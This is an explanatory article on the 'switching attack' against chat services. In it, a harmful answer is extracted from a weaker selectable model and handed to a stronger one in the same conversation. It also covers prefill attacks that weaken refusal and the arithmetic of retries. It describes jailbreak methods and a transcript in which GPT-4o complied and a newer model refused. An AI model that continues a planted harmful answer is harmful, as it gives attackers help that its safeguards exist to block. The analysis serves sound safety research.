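# Jailbreaking by switching models: when a chat service is only as secure as its weakest selectable model

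## How one conversation can pass through several models

Chat services such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text by continuing the text they receive. Each service offers several models, and a single conversation can move between them when the user switches models or the service does so automatically. Some models can do much more than others, and some are easier to jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

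### What a model reads before it replies

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between replies. Before each reply, it rereads the transcript, which is the full text of the conversation so far. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* calls each request to a model "independent and stateless", and Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full history with every request. Both companies can also store the history on their own servers, so that the developer sends only the new message. The model still processes the earlier text, and OpenAI bills for it as input each time.

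A transcript is a list of messages, or turns. Each has content and a role, which is "user" for what the person wrote, "assistant" for the model's replies, or "system" for instructions from whoever runs the service. The request names the model that should answer, but the individual messages don't include a model name. Anthropic's API returns the name of the model that wrote a reply, but in a separate field from the content. To continue the conversation, the developer copies only the content into the history as an assistant turn, so the name is lost.

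OpenAI's guide uses a knock-knock joke as its example, with the assistant's line, "Who's there?", typed in by the developer. Suppose instead that a user types "knock knock" to an older model, which replies "Who's there?" The user then picks a newer model from the menu and types "Orange." The newer model receives all three turns. The middle one has the same label as the newer model's own replies would have, and nothing in the list records that another model wrote it. The newer model will very probably continue with the obvious reply, "Orange who?", just as the older one would have.

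### How the model changes

The user can switch models with the model selector, a menu for choosing which model answers. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, users of the Claude app can switch at any point in a conversation, and the change takes effect from the next response. As recently as March 2026, Anthropic's *How can I change the model version that I'm chatting with?* (2026) warned that choosing another model in an existing chat would start a new chat. ChatGPT's selector also kept older models when GPT-6 arrived, and paying users can choose GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the newer GPT-6 models, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*.

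A router is software that chooses which model answers a user's message, often by estimating how hard the question is. OpenAI built one into ChatGPT with GPT-5 and then added manual modes, as The Decoder reported in *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. TechRadar described a later version of the menu, in which the default setting automatically chose a version of the model based on the question's complexity. In company and university workspaces without a special medical configuration, the fast Instant option no longer moves up to a higher thinking level by itself, though legacy models may still route requests automatically for safety, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits*. Usage limits trigger a cruder kind of routing. For example, a subscriber to the $200 Pro plan who uses up the weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro continues on GPT-5.6.

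The remaining route is a fallback, in which the service re-runs a blocked request on another, usually less capable, model. Anthropic does this with Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Safety classifiers, separate models that block inputs or outputs they classify as dangerous, check every request to Fable. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app sends the blocked request to an Opus model, currently Opus 5 for biology and chemistry and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity, and the answer appears in the same conversation. The user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. The selector then stays on Opus, but the user can switch back to Fable at any time.

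Transcripts generally don't identify which model wrote each reply, but Anthropic's developer interface marks fallbacks from one model to another. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the interface inserts a marker naming both models at the point in the assistant turn where one takes over from the other. Developers must return the marker in its original place, because the interface uses its position to validate the model's reasoning records on either side. For about an hour after a fallback, the interface may send requests straight to the substitute model. Those replies carry no marker because no model declined the requests.

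Services could avoid this by offering a single model, but they have reasons to keep several, most obviously cost and speed. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Luna as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and gives it to users of its Free and Go plans, who have unlimited everyday text chats. Using a large model to answer most of those messages would be wasteful. Users also grow attached to particular models. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it after users complained. On 13 February 2026, OpenAI retired GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT but left the developer interface unchanged.

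### Refusal training and safety classifiers

A provider can stop a harmful answer inside the model or outside it. Refusal training makes the model itself tend to decline harmful requests. A safety classifier runs outside the model and can stop an exchange even when the model would have answered. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, lists training to refuse and monitoring of interactions among the most common safeguards in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and providers often combine them. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 has protections "trained into the model, along with real-time checks and monitoring".

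A refusal by the model and a block by a classifier can look alike from outside. According to Anthropic's guide to fallback billing, its interface reports both as a refusal, and a developer has to read a further field to learn whether a classifier was responsible. However, the two safeguards fail in different ways. Refusal training produces a tendency that the whole transcript can strengthen or weaken. A classifier separately assesses whatever text the provider gives it, and only for the subjects the provider built it to cover. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, as well as the latest message. A user who switches back after a fallback may therefore trigger another one, because the original request is still in the conversation.

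Anthropic sets safeguards separately for each model and subject, based on what the model can do. Opus 5.5 has biology classifiers similar to those on Fable 5, while Opus 5, which Anthropic considers less capable in biology, has biology safeguards similar to those on the older Opus 4.8. Switching models during a conversation can therefore change which classifiers apply. Dedicated protection can make a large difference. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies reported that the UK institute's team needed roughly five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes on other kinds of harm.

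### Measuring how easily a model gives way

Researchers usually report the results of such tests as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, on which a jailbreak gets a harmful answer. Whether a study counts requests or attempts can change the rate a good deal. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that if every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A jailbreak that works on 1% of attempts will thus succeed on a given request about 60% of the time if the attacker can try 90 times.

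A jailbreak's measured success rate also depends on how replies are scored. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight jailbreaks on three small open models, using several scoring methods. One jailbreak, which translates the request into less widely used languages, had a success rate of 96.0% when every reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. The rate fell to 2.7% when another language model graded whether the reply was specific and convincing. The researchers reviewed 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. A success rate therefore means little without its scoring rule, because two studies with different rules may report very different rates for the same weakness.

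### Less robust and less capable

A less capable model can usually do less harm, however easy it is to jailbreak. A less robust model is one that is easier to jailbreak, whatever its ability. There is only weak evidence that less capable models are also less robust, or that each new model is harder to jailbreak than the last.

The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort companies put into them. Davies, who presented data from the same competition, saw robustness rise slightly with capability, but much less than with deliberate investment. The team needed ten minutes to jailbreak one leading model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another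 released six months later. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), a study of open models, found a similar pattern with size. The larger of two gpt-oss models from OpenAI was more robust, but Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters was easier to jailbreak than the gpt-oss model with 20 billion.

Even within one company's range, a newer model can be easier to jailbreak than an older one. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Claude models with the same 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only when at least four of five judge models agreed. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5, 5.76% against the older Opus 4.8 and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest. The Fable 5.1 figure is not fully comparable with the others, because Franco used a different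 model to write those attacks. The models were also vulnerable on different subjects. Opus 4.8 complied more often with technical requests such as exploit development, where the rates for both Fable models were close to zero, whereas persuasion worked on Fable 5.1 in 45.6% of attempts on psychological manipulation. The least robust model in a selector may therefore depend on what the attacker wants, and release dates do not reliably identify it.

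Elaborate jailbreaks tend to make a model's answers worse, since the model has to process the disguise as well as the question, but the loss shrinks as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for 28 jailbreaks on five sets of biology and other science questions. The small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. On every set of questions, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still scored higher than Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model, did without a jailbreak. An attacker who can get a harmful answer from a weaker model therefore still has a reason to want one from a stronger model.

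### Chat apps and developer interfaces

How much of a transcript an attacker controls depends on how they access the model. In a chat app, the service assembles the transcript. Users write their own turns and can often edit them, but only the service's models can add assistant turns. An attacker who wants a harmful assistant turn in the history must first get one of those models to produce it.

Developers connect their own software to a model through an application programming interface (API), which usually lets them supply the transcript. They name the model in each request, so they can switch models by changing one word. Anthropic states that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that developers can write them themselves. Developers can use this to show a model examples of the replies they want. An attacker with API access can also write the harmful assistant turn by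 hand, and so may not need a less robust model at all.

Anthropic has begun to narrow this freedom. Models newer than its Claude 4.5 generation reject a prefill, which is text the caller supplies as the start of the model's reply, but they still accept finished assistant turns earlier in the transcript. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged when a caller sends back a thinking block, which is an encrypted record of the model's reasoning. The API rejects an altered history unless the caller has chosen to have the affected thinking blocks dropped instead. Anthropic enforces this check by default for accounts created since the end of August 2026.

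When a chat app lets users switch models mid-conversation, a harmful answer from a less robust model stays in the transcript, and a more capable model then receives it as an assistant turn, just like one of its own. If that makes the second model more likely to continue the harmful answer, the service's most capable model is only as secure as the least robust model that can share a conversation with it.

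## The switching attack, step by step

In a post of 29 December 2025, listed under GreaterWrong's *Jailbreaking AIs*, Alice Blair argued that a chat service is normally only as secure as the weakest model in its selector. In the switching attack, an attacker gets a harmful answer from that model, switches to a more capable one in the same conversation and asks it to improve the answer. Blair's example was switching from the older GPT-4o to the much more capable GPT-5.2 Pro, both available in ChatGPT at the time. When Blair last checked, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok allowed such a switch, but Claude.ai did not.

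Blair acknowledged that smarter models sometimes resist the trick, and thought developers might be able to train most of the weakness away, but was very unsure about that. One commenter expected reasoning to fix the problem fairly soon, because a model that works through a request before answering is less likely to carry on from the earlier text.

### What each step needs

Suppose a user sends a forbidden request to the older model, gets an answer, and then asks the stronger model for a more detailed version. That last message can be harmless by itself, since the harmful content is already in the transcript.

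The older model has to answer first, and it rarely complies with a direct harmful request. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) sent 70 such requests to nine models, including GPT-4o. On a harm scale from 0 to 5, even the most compliant model averaged less than 0.6. So the attacker still needs a jailbreak, and switching only lets them use it on an easier target.

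A jailbreak can also fail without a refusal. *JailMeter* (2026) re-tested 11 jailbreaks on 12 Llama and GPT models. The jailbreaks succeeded less often on some smaller models than on larger ones, because the smaller models couldn't follow complicated, multi-step jailbreaks and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. Such answers give the stronger model little to build on.

The service then has to pass the older model's answer to the stronger one unchanged. If switching models opens a new chat, the attacker can still paste the answer into a message, but the stronger model will receive it as the user's text instead of as an earlier reply. The switch may also bring in a stricter safety classifier. If that classifier checks the whole conversation, as some of Anthropic's do, it could block an answer that the older model's classifier let through.

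Finally, the stronger model has to continue. Earlier compliance in the transcript can make this more likely, as Microsoft (2025) showed with assistant turns that the attacker had made up. A reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless to the attacker, because the stronger model might only give general safety advice or tidy up the older answer. The attack has succeeded only if the new answer is more useful for the harmful purpose than the old one.

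### How much easier some models are to jailbreak

The attack depends on a gap in robustness between two models, which can be very wide. In 2026 an independent researcher tested one jailbreak template on 23 models from seven providers, using 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Only answers with the highest possible score counted as successes. The template succeeded on 84% to 100% of requests against the nine most vulnerable models. Four models never gave a fully jailbroken answer: Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5. Anthropic's older Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every request.

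Hagendorff and colleagues found similar differences a year earlier. They had four reasoning models try to talk the nine target models into harmful answers over ten turns. DeepSeek-V3 gave an answer with the maximum harm score for 90% of the requests, GPT-4o for 61%, OpenAI's o4-mini for 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet for 3%. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks on ten models under the same conditions, and the attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 74.5% of the time on average.

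Many of the widest gaps, though, are between different companies' models, and a chat service such as ChatGPT or Claude offers only its own company's. For *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks, which they defined as ones that work on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one subject, such as biology or hacking. They estimated that finding one by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. If one exists, finding it this way would probably cost an attacker more than $14,000, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). FAR.AI applies the weakest-model argument to the whole market, because an attacker refused by one company's model can try another's. But that attacker gets only the weaker model's answer,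 unless they take it back to the stronger model.

FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. For this kind of attack, switching down a generation would have given an attacker no advantage that the tests could detect. Blair's example is also out of date, since ChatGPT no longer offers GPT-4o. A selector is most exposed when it keeps a model that predates its developer's main investment in safeguards, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to.

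The same model can also be easier to jailbreak in one setting than in another. In the test on 23 models, the template worked on 99% of requests to Kimi K2.5 without reasoning and on 24% with it. For the newer Kimi K3, reasoning lowered the rate from 20% to zero. A menu that offers a fast mode and a thinking mode may therefore contain a weaker target even if both use the same model. The Kimi results partly support the commenter who hoped reasoning would help, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash the rate rose from 92% to 99% when reasoning was on.

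### When the newer model is the easier target

The switching attack assumes that the older model is easier to jailbreak, which is often true. *JailMeter* found that success rates generally fell in newer models, most clearly within a single family. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own tests, also found a large gap between earlier and more recent generations. Its two most robust models were o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with about 17% of attacks succeeding on average. Yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered every request when the independent researcher used the single template, so a low average across many attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist the particular one an attacker chooses.

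There are also clear exceptions. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) tested four generations of Google's open Gemma models and found attack success rates of 21.3%, 19.0%, 33.7% and 12.3%, respectively. Every run against the third generation succeeded more often than any run against the second or fourth. Timm and colleagues reported that experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but at least as many in Grok 4.5 as in Grok 4.3 for each of the four other subjects.

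Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave two generations of models the same 726 hostile prompts and had people rate the answers. Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5. The size of the increase is unclear because the paper reports overall increases of 8% and 10%, but the success rates it lists imply larger ones. The newer models also refused less often, which may explain part of the change.

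Blair expected some future AI to be too intelligent, and too aware of its own goals, for people to manipulate it this way. A commenter objected that carefully crafted noise still fools neural networks regardless of their size or ability. Davies recalled that people had once expected smarter models to become robust simply by understanding the situation, but Davies had not yet seen evidence that this was the main cause of the improvement. The UK institute's team had still jailbroken every model it tested.

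### When switching beats asking directly

Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on three probabilities. Let *a* be the chance that the older model complies with a forbidden request, *b* the chance that the stronger model complies in a new chat, and *c* the chance that the stronger model complies after reading the older one's harmful answer. The whole chain succeeds with probability *a* × *c*. It helps the attacker only if

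*a* × *c* > *b*, or equivalently *c* > *b* / *a*.

With the invented values *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.3, the chain succeeds with probability 0.24. This makes it twelve times as likely to succeed as asking the stronger model directly, but far less likely than asking the older model, which succeeds with probability 0.8. For these values of *a* and *b*, switching beats asking the stronger model directly whenever *c* is above 0.025. So the attack can be a serious problem even if the stronger model refuses most of the time.

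In one sense, a service is trivially as insecure as its weakest model, because an attacker can always take that model's answer and leave. Blair goes further and claims that the attacker can get the stronger model's help just as easily. Since the chain succeeds with probability *a* × *c*, this is exactly true only if *c* is 1, and roughly true if *c* is close to 1. Otherwise, by this measure, the service is less secure than its strongest model alone but more secure than its weakest.

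Nobody has measured *c* for pairs of real models, but *a* and *b* are known for some of them, which is enough to calculate how high *c* would have to be. The Claude figures below come from *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports attacks on both Opus 4.8 and the more capable Fable 5, using single persuasive messages and an automated search that keeps rewriting the prompt. The OpenAI figures are from Hagendorff and colleagues.

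| Switch | Attack used to measure *a* and *b* | *a* | *b* | *c* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 14% |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | Automated search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 | Automated search | 8.52% | 8.75% | Cannot help |
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | Ten-turn conversation | 61.4% | 34.3% | 56% |

The threshold depends heavily on the attack. With a persuasive message, the attacker gains from switching to Fable 5 if it continues more than about one time in seven. With the automated search, Fable 5 would have to continue more than half the time, because the search already works fairly well on it directly. Switching from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 can't help in this comparison, because Fable 5.1 was jailbroken slightly more often than Opus 4.8, although Franco used a different attacking model in that round.

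These averages also combine subjects with different results. For exploit development, where *b* is close to zero for both Fable models, almost any value of *c* would be high enough. In the automated search, Fable 5 replied to only 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the attempts that got a reply, the two models complied almost equally often, at 9.7% and 10.1%. If an earlier harmful answer in the transcript made Fable 5 more likely to reply, most of its advantage could disappear, but Franco didn't test this.

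### Repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once. With the invented values above, and if every attempt is independent, the probability that at least one of ten direct requests to the stronger model succeeds is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. The probability that at least one of ten complete runs of the switching attack succeeds is 1 − 0.76^10, or about 94%.

The attacker can do better by not starting over each time. Once the older model has given a harmful answer, that answer stays in the transcript, so the attacker only has to retry the last message, in many chat apps by editing and resending it. The probability that at least one of ten attempts at this step succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. On average, the attacker needs 1/*a* + 1/*c* messages, or between four and five, compared with 1/*b*, or 50, when asking the stronger model directly.

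Retries therefore bring the service much closer to Blair's description. A stronger model that refuses 70% of the time offers almost no protection if the attacker can ask ten times. But retries also help an attacker who doesn't switch. After a hundred direct requests, the chance of success reaches 87%, so a patient attacker gains less from switching than a hurried one.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the stronger model never continues for half of requests and continues 60% of the time for the other half. The average *c* is still 0.3, but ten attempts succeed for only about 50% of requests instead of 97%. In the extreme case, where the model always continues for 30% of requests and never for the rest, retries don't help at all.

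Real prompts differ in this way. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) ran 3,212 prompts repeatedly on twelve models. On every model, 151 of the prompts worked at least 90% of the time, and another 215 worked at most 10% of the time. Many of the others worked on some models and not on others. Even when two models had the same training recipe, only about 61% of the prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on one did so on the other. An attacker whose jailbreak works on the older model can therefore try it on the stronger one first, and sometimes won't need to switch.

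*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that ten attempts are worth more than one only if they differ, either because the attacker changes the wording or because the model or its defences behave randomly. Repeating an identical message to a model that always gives the same reply counts as one attempt. If a tester records *M* attempts on a request and *k* succeed, the chance that a random selection of *N* of those attempts includes a success is exactly 1 − C(*M* − *k*, *N*) / C(*M*, *N*), where C(*a*, *N*) is the number of ways to choose *N* items from *a*. This formula doesn't assume that the attempts are independent. Averaging the result over all requests gives the effect of retries without treating every request as equally hard.

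Retries can make a large difference, even without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests unchanged to Llama 2. In the main test, which used one reply per request, none succeeded under their stricter scoring method. When they collected 100 replies to each request, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer. This suggests that a single refusal is weak evidence of safety, although the model is small and old, and the experiment tested direct requests rather than switching.

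### Documented attempts

Only a few real attempts give any indication of *c*. When a commenter on Blair's post asked for examples, a reply pointed to Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker who had reportedly just used the method on OpenAI's new image model. This was probably GPT Image 1.5, which OpenAI released on 16 December 2025 (*The new ChatGPT Images is here*, 2025). The example suggests that the attack can work, but an image model may have quite different safeguards from a model that writes text.

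*Jailbreaking Attempt*, a transcript from 9 October 2025, shows the opposite outcome. It records two voice conversations with GPT-4o in the ChatGPT app. In the first, GPT-4o refused a direct request and a simple attempt to disguise it. In the second, which was much longer, the user eventually got GPT-4o to comply. The user then switched to text and to GPT-5 Thinking mini, a small reasoning model, which refused the next request and offered to help with defensive research instead.

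This is almost exactly the sequence Blair described, and it failed at the last step. The failure is limited evidence against the attack, however, because the user had discussed jailbreaking openly for much of the conversation, which probably made the purpose easy to recognise. The final message was also another explicit request, whereas the switching attack relies on an innocent-sounding request for a better version.

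Above all, it was only one attempt. After a single refusal, the usual 95% upper limit for *c* is still 0.95. A single success would be just as uninformative, since *c* could then be as low as 0.05. To be reasonably confident that *c* is below 0.1, a tester would need 29 independent attempts without a success. Neither example includes a comparison with a new chat, so we can't estimate *b* from them either. Without that comparison, even a successful attempt could mean only that the stronger model was easy to persuade.

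### Controlled tests of model switching

Nobody appears to have published a controlled measurement of *c* for ordinary text conversations. Such a test would compare how the stronger model responds to the same forbidden requests in a new chat and after a harmful answer from the older model. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested harmful requests under the name "model switching", but its models exchanged internal states instead of text and generated nothing between switches.

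Several studies have tested switching on harmless tasks. In the most relevant one, *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had one model do the first part of a series of tasks, such as shopping online and planning trips, and another model finish it. They compared the second model's behaviour with how it behaved when it handled the whole series itself. On their scale, 0 meant that the first model's history had no effect, and 1 meant that the second model behaved just as the first would have.

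The models tended to pick up habits from the history they inherited. When shopping by itself, the larger Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the budget and checked its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B. After it inherited the smaller model's history, it did both almost as rarely as the smaller model. The smaller model also became more careful after reading the larger one's history. Replacing the history with a summary weakened the effect considerably.

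A strong model can thus pick up bad habits just by reading a weaker model's work. Its refusal of harmful requests may be harder to displace, because developers train models specifically to refuse and probably put much less effort into making them mention a shopping budget. The study also gave the models no reason to depart from the earlier model's example. However, an attacker can choose the request and the wording to make continuing seem natural.

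*Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared every pairing of nine models, switching at the last turn of each conversation. The effect depended on which model came first. DeepSeek-v3.2 scored about 0.04 lower on questions about a text after taking over from GPT-5-nano, whereas GPT-5-nano scored about 0.04 higher after taking over from Gemini 3. Switches between GPT-5 variants changed almost nothing. If refusal works similarly, then *c* doesn't depend on the stronger model alone. A service with nine models would have to test all 72 switches, because a good result for one wouldn't guarantee the others.

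A safety test could borrow the design of *The Handoff Tax* (2026). In one of its experiments, a task arrives in pieces, one per message. One model answers the first few messages, then another takes over in the same conversation. The second model receives the earlier replies as plain text, without the hidden reasoning. The study measured only the quality and cost of the work. Testers could replace the tasks with forbidden requests and vary when the stronger model takes over.

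### What the stronger model adds to the harm

With the invented values, 24% of attackers who try once get a harmful answer from the stronger model, 56% get one only from the older model, and 20% get no harmful answer. The request determines how much worse the first outcome is than the second. The stronger model adds little if the older one can already write a good scam email. But when a task needs expert knowledge, the older model's answer may contain mistakes that only the stronger model can correct.

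A capable model may still be able to correct a good deal after someone jailbreaks it. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) introduced a measure of the share of normal performance that a model loses when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues found that this loss is much smaller for more capable models. Under jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort came within a few percentage points of Opus 4.5's normal performance on four of five sets of science questions.

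The switching attack may reduce the model's performance even less than most of the jailbreaks in that study. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which the model had to decode before it could answer. Performance fell more when a jailbreak added more text to the question (rank correlation 0.69), and jailbreaks without ciphers reduced performance very little for all but the smallest model. In a switching attack, the stronger model gets a short request in plain language. Any elaborate disguise was meant for the older model, although it remains in the transcript.

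Jailbreaks may still make a model worse at difficult work. Across all the models, Zhu and colleagues found a performance loss of 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning, compared with 12.0% on those that needed the least. In a preliminary test with a few of the jailbreaks, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on an agentic task. An attacker who wants a fact will therefore probably lose less than one who wants help with a long project.

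The older model's answer can also make the stronger model's work worse. Choi and colleagues found that strong models generally did worse after inheriting a weaker model's history than when they worked alone. With the full history from Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-27B completed 23.7% of the remaining tasks on average. With a summary, it completed 29.9%, still less than it achieved alone. This could also happen in a switching attack if the stronger model builds on the older answer's mistakes instead of correcting them. An attacker could avoid some of this by asking the stronger model to start from scratch, but the model may be more likely to refuse a request that relies less on the earlier answer.

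## Why starting a model's answer for it weakens refusal

Most of the evidence that existing text can weaken a model's refusal comes from experiments with prefill, where the caller writes the start of the reply and the model continues it.

Developers mostly use prefill to control the form of an answer. If a program needs JSON, a standard structured data format, the developer can start the reply with an opening brace, and the model will normally continue with data instead of a chatty introduction. A translation service can likewise start the reply with "Here is the translation:". Both examples come from *Sockpuppeting*, an article by the security vendor TrendAI. *Sockpuppeting* also quotes an OpenAI engineer on why OpenAI didn't plan to offer prefill: "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

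An attacker uses the same feature to begin the reply to a forbidden request with words that agree to help, then lets the model supply the rest. Some providers have withdrawn prefill, but anyone can still use it by downloading an open-weight model for free and running it on their own computer.

### How the opening changes the probability of a refusal

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the request *x* and all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole reply *y* with *n* tokens is the product of these steps:

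*P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*₁ | *x*) × *P*(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) × … × *P*(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)

The probability of a refusal, like that of any other reply, depends on the model's choice of each token. A prefill of *k* tokens fixes *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, so the model first chooses at token *k* + 1, given both the request and the supplied opening. If the model would normally have refused within those first *k* tokens, the prefill removes its best chance to refuse.

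Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts its reply to a forbidden request with a refusing phrase 98% of the time and an accepting phrase 2% of the time. After a refusing phrase, it always refuses. After an accepting phrase, it changes course and refuses 10% of the time. The total probability of a refusal is

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.982.

If an attacker supplies the accepting phrase, the probability of a refusal falls to 10% and the probability of a harmful answer rises from 1.8% to 90%, although the model hasn't changed.

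A second model might start its replies in the same way but change course 95% of the time after an accepting phrase. Without prefill, it would give a harmful answer to 0.1% of requests, compared with 1.8% for the first model, a difference that a small test could easily miss. With prefill, it would give a harmful answer to 5% of requests, compared with 90% for the first model. A model's refusal rate without prefill is therefore a poor guide to what it will do once a harmful answer has begun.

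### Safety training and the first few tokens

Chat models from 2023 and 2024 behaved much like the more vulnerable model in this example. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared the chat versions of Llama 2 and Google's first-generation Gemma with their base versions, which had learned to continue text but had no safety training. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

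The researchers then started the base models' replies with refusing phrases. Without them, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. When the reply began "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%. In ordinary writing, people who refuse to give something rarely go on to give it, and the base models had already learned this pattern. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe just by making a few opening words very likely.

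To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models token by token. They used harmful answers to the same 330 instructions, which a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had written. At each position in an answer, they measured how much the two models' probabilities for the next token differed. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

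*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) log [*P*(*v*) / *Q*(*v*)],

where *P* and *Q* are the chat and base models' probabilities and the sum runs over every possible next token *v*. The divergence is zero if the two models agree exactly. It was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

In the invented example, suppose the base version of the first model starts with a refusing phrase 10% of the time and switches to refusing after an accepting phrase 5% of the time. If each choice counts as one step, the divergence (using natural logarithms) is 2.16 at the opening and 0.02 afterwards, so by this measure training changed the opening about a hundred times as much as what comes after it.

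Qi and colleagues also gave the chat models the first *k* tokens of the harmful answers as a prefill. As *k* increased, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50%.

They traced the problem to the training examples. People who write examples of refusals don't usually begin with a harmful answer and then stop halfway. Reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalises the model for its own replies, has a similar gap. Once the model nearly always begins those replies with a refusal, it rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it is rarely penalised there.

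More recent measurements suggest that the problem persists, but that how deep refusal goes depends at least partly on training. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two training methods on three models, measuring how much each method reduced the likelihood of unsafe text at every position up to token 128. Between tokens 20 and 100, a method that introduces training examples in stages had 2.7 times the effect of a standard method.

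### What happens inside the model

A model seems to still recognise a request as harmful when a prefill gets it to answer. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested this on small open models using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. When the reply began with an accepting phrase, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 3% of harmful requests, down from 100%. The probe gave the requests that the model now answered a harmfulness score of 0.975, about the same as the 0.966 for requests it had refused without a prefill.

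Part of this result was inevitable, as Kwon points out, because the probe read the model's activity at the end of the user's message, and a prefill that comes later can't change that activity. But the scores do rule out the possibility that the model complied because it failed to recognise harmful requests.

Kwon then looked for where in the reply refusal breaks down by adding the harmfulness signal back at different positions. The test covered only the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding the signal throughout this span brought refusals back to 41%, and adding it only in the first half brought them to 42%. Adding it only in the second half yielded 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the first position yielded 9%. This refines the earlier finding by suggesting that refusal depends on a run of early tokens, not just the first one.

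A further test suggests that prefill can work without disabling any special safety mechanism. A model's attention determines which earlier tokens it draws on when it writes the next one. In a base model without safety training, Kwon blocked the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill. The share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when a similar amount of attention was blocked elsewhere. A base model thus follows a harmful opening for the same reason it follows any other, and safety training seems to leave much of this tendency in place.

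Most of the models Kwon tested had fewer than four billion parameters, and the attack was somewhat weaker on two larger ones. Qwen2.5-7B still refused 24% of requests after the prefill, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium refused 15%.

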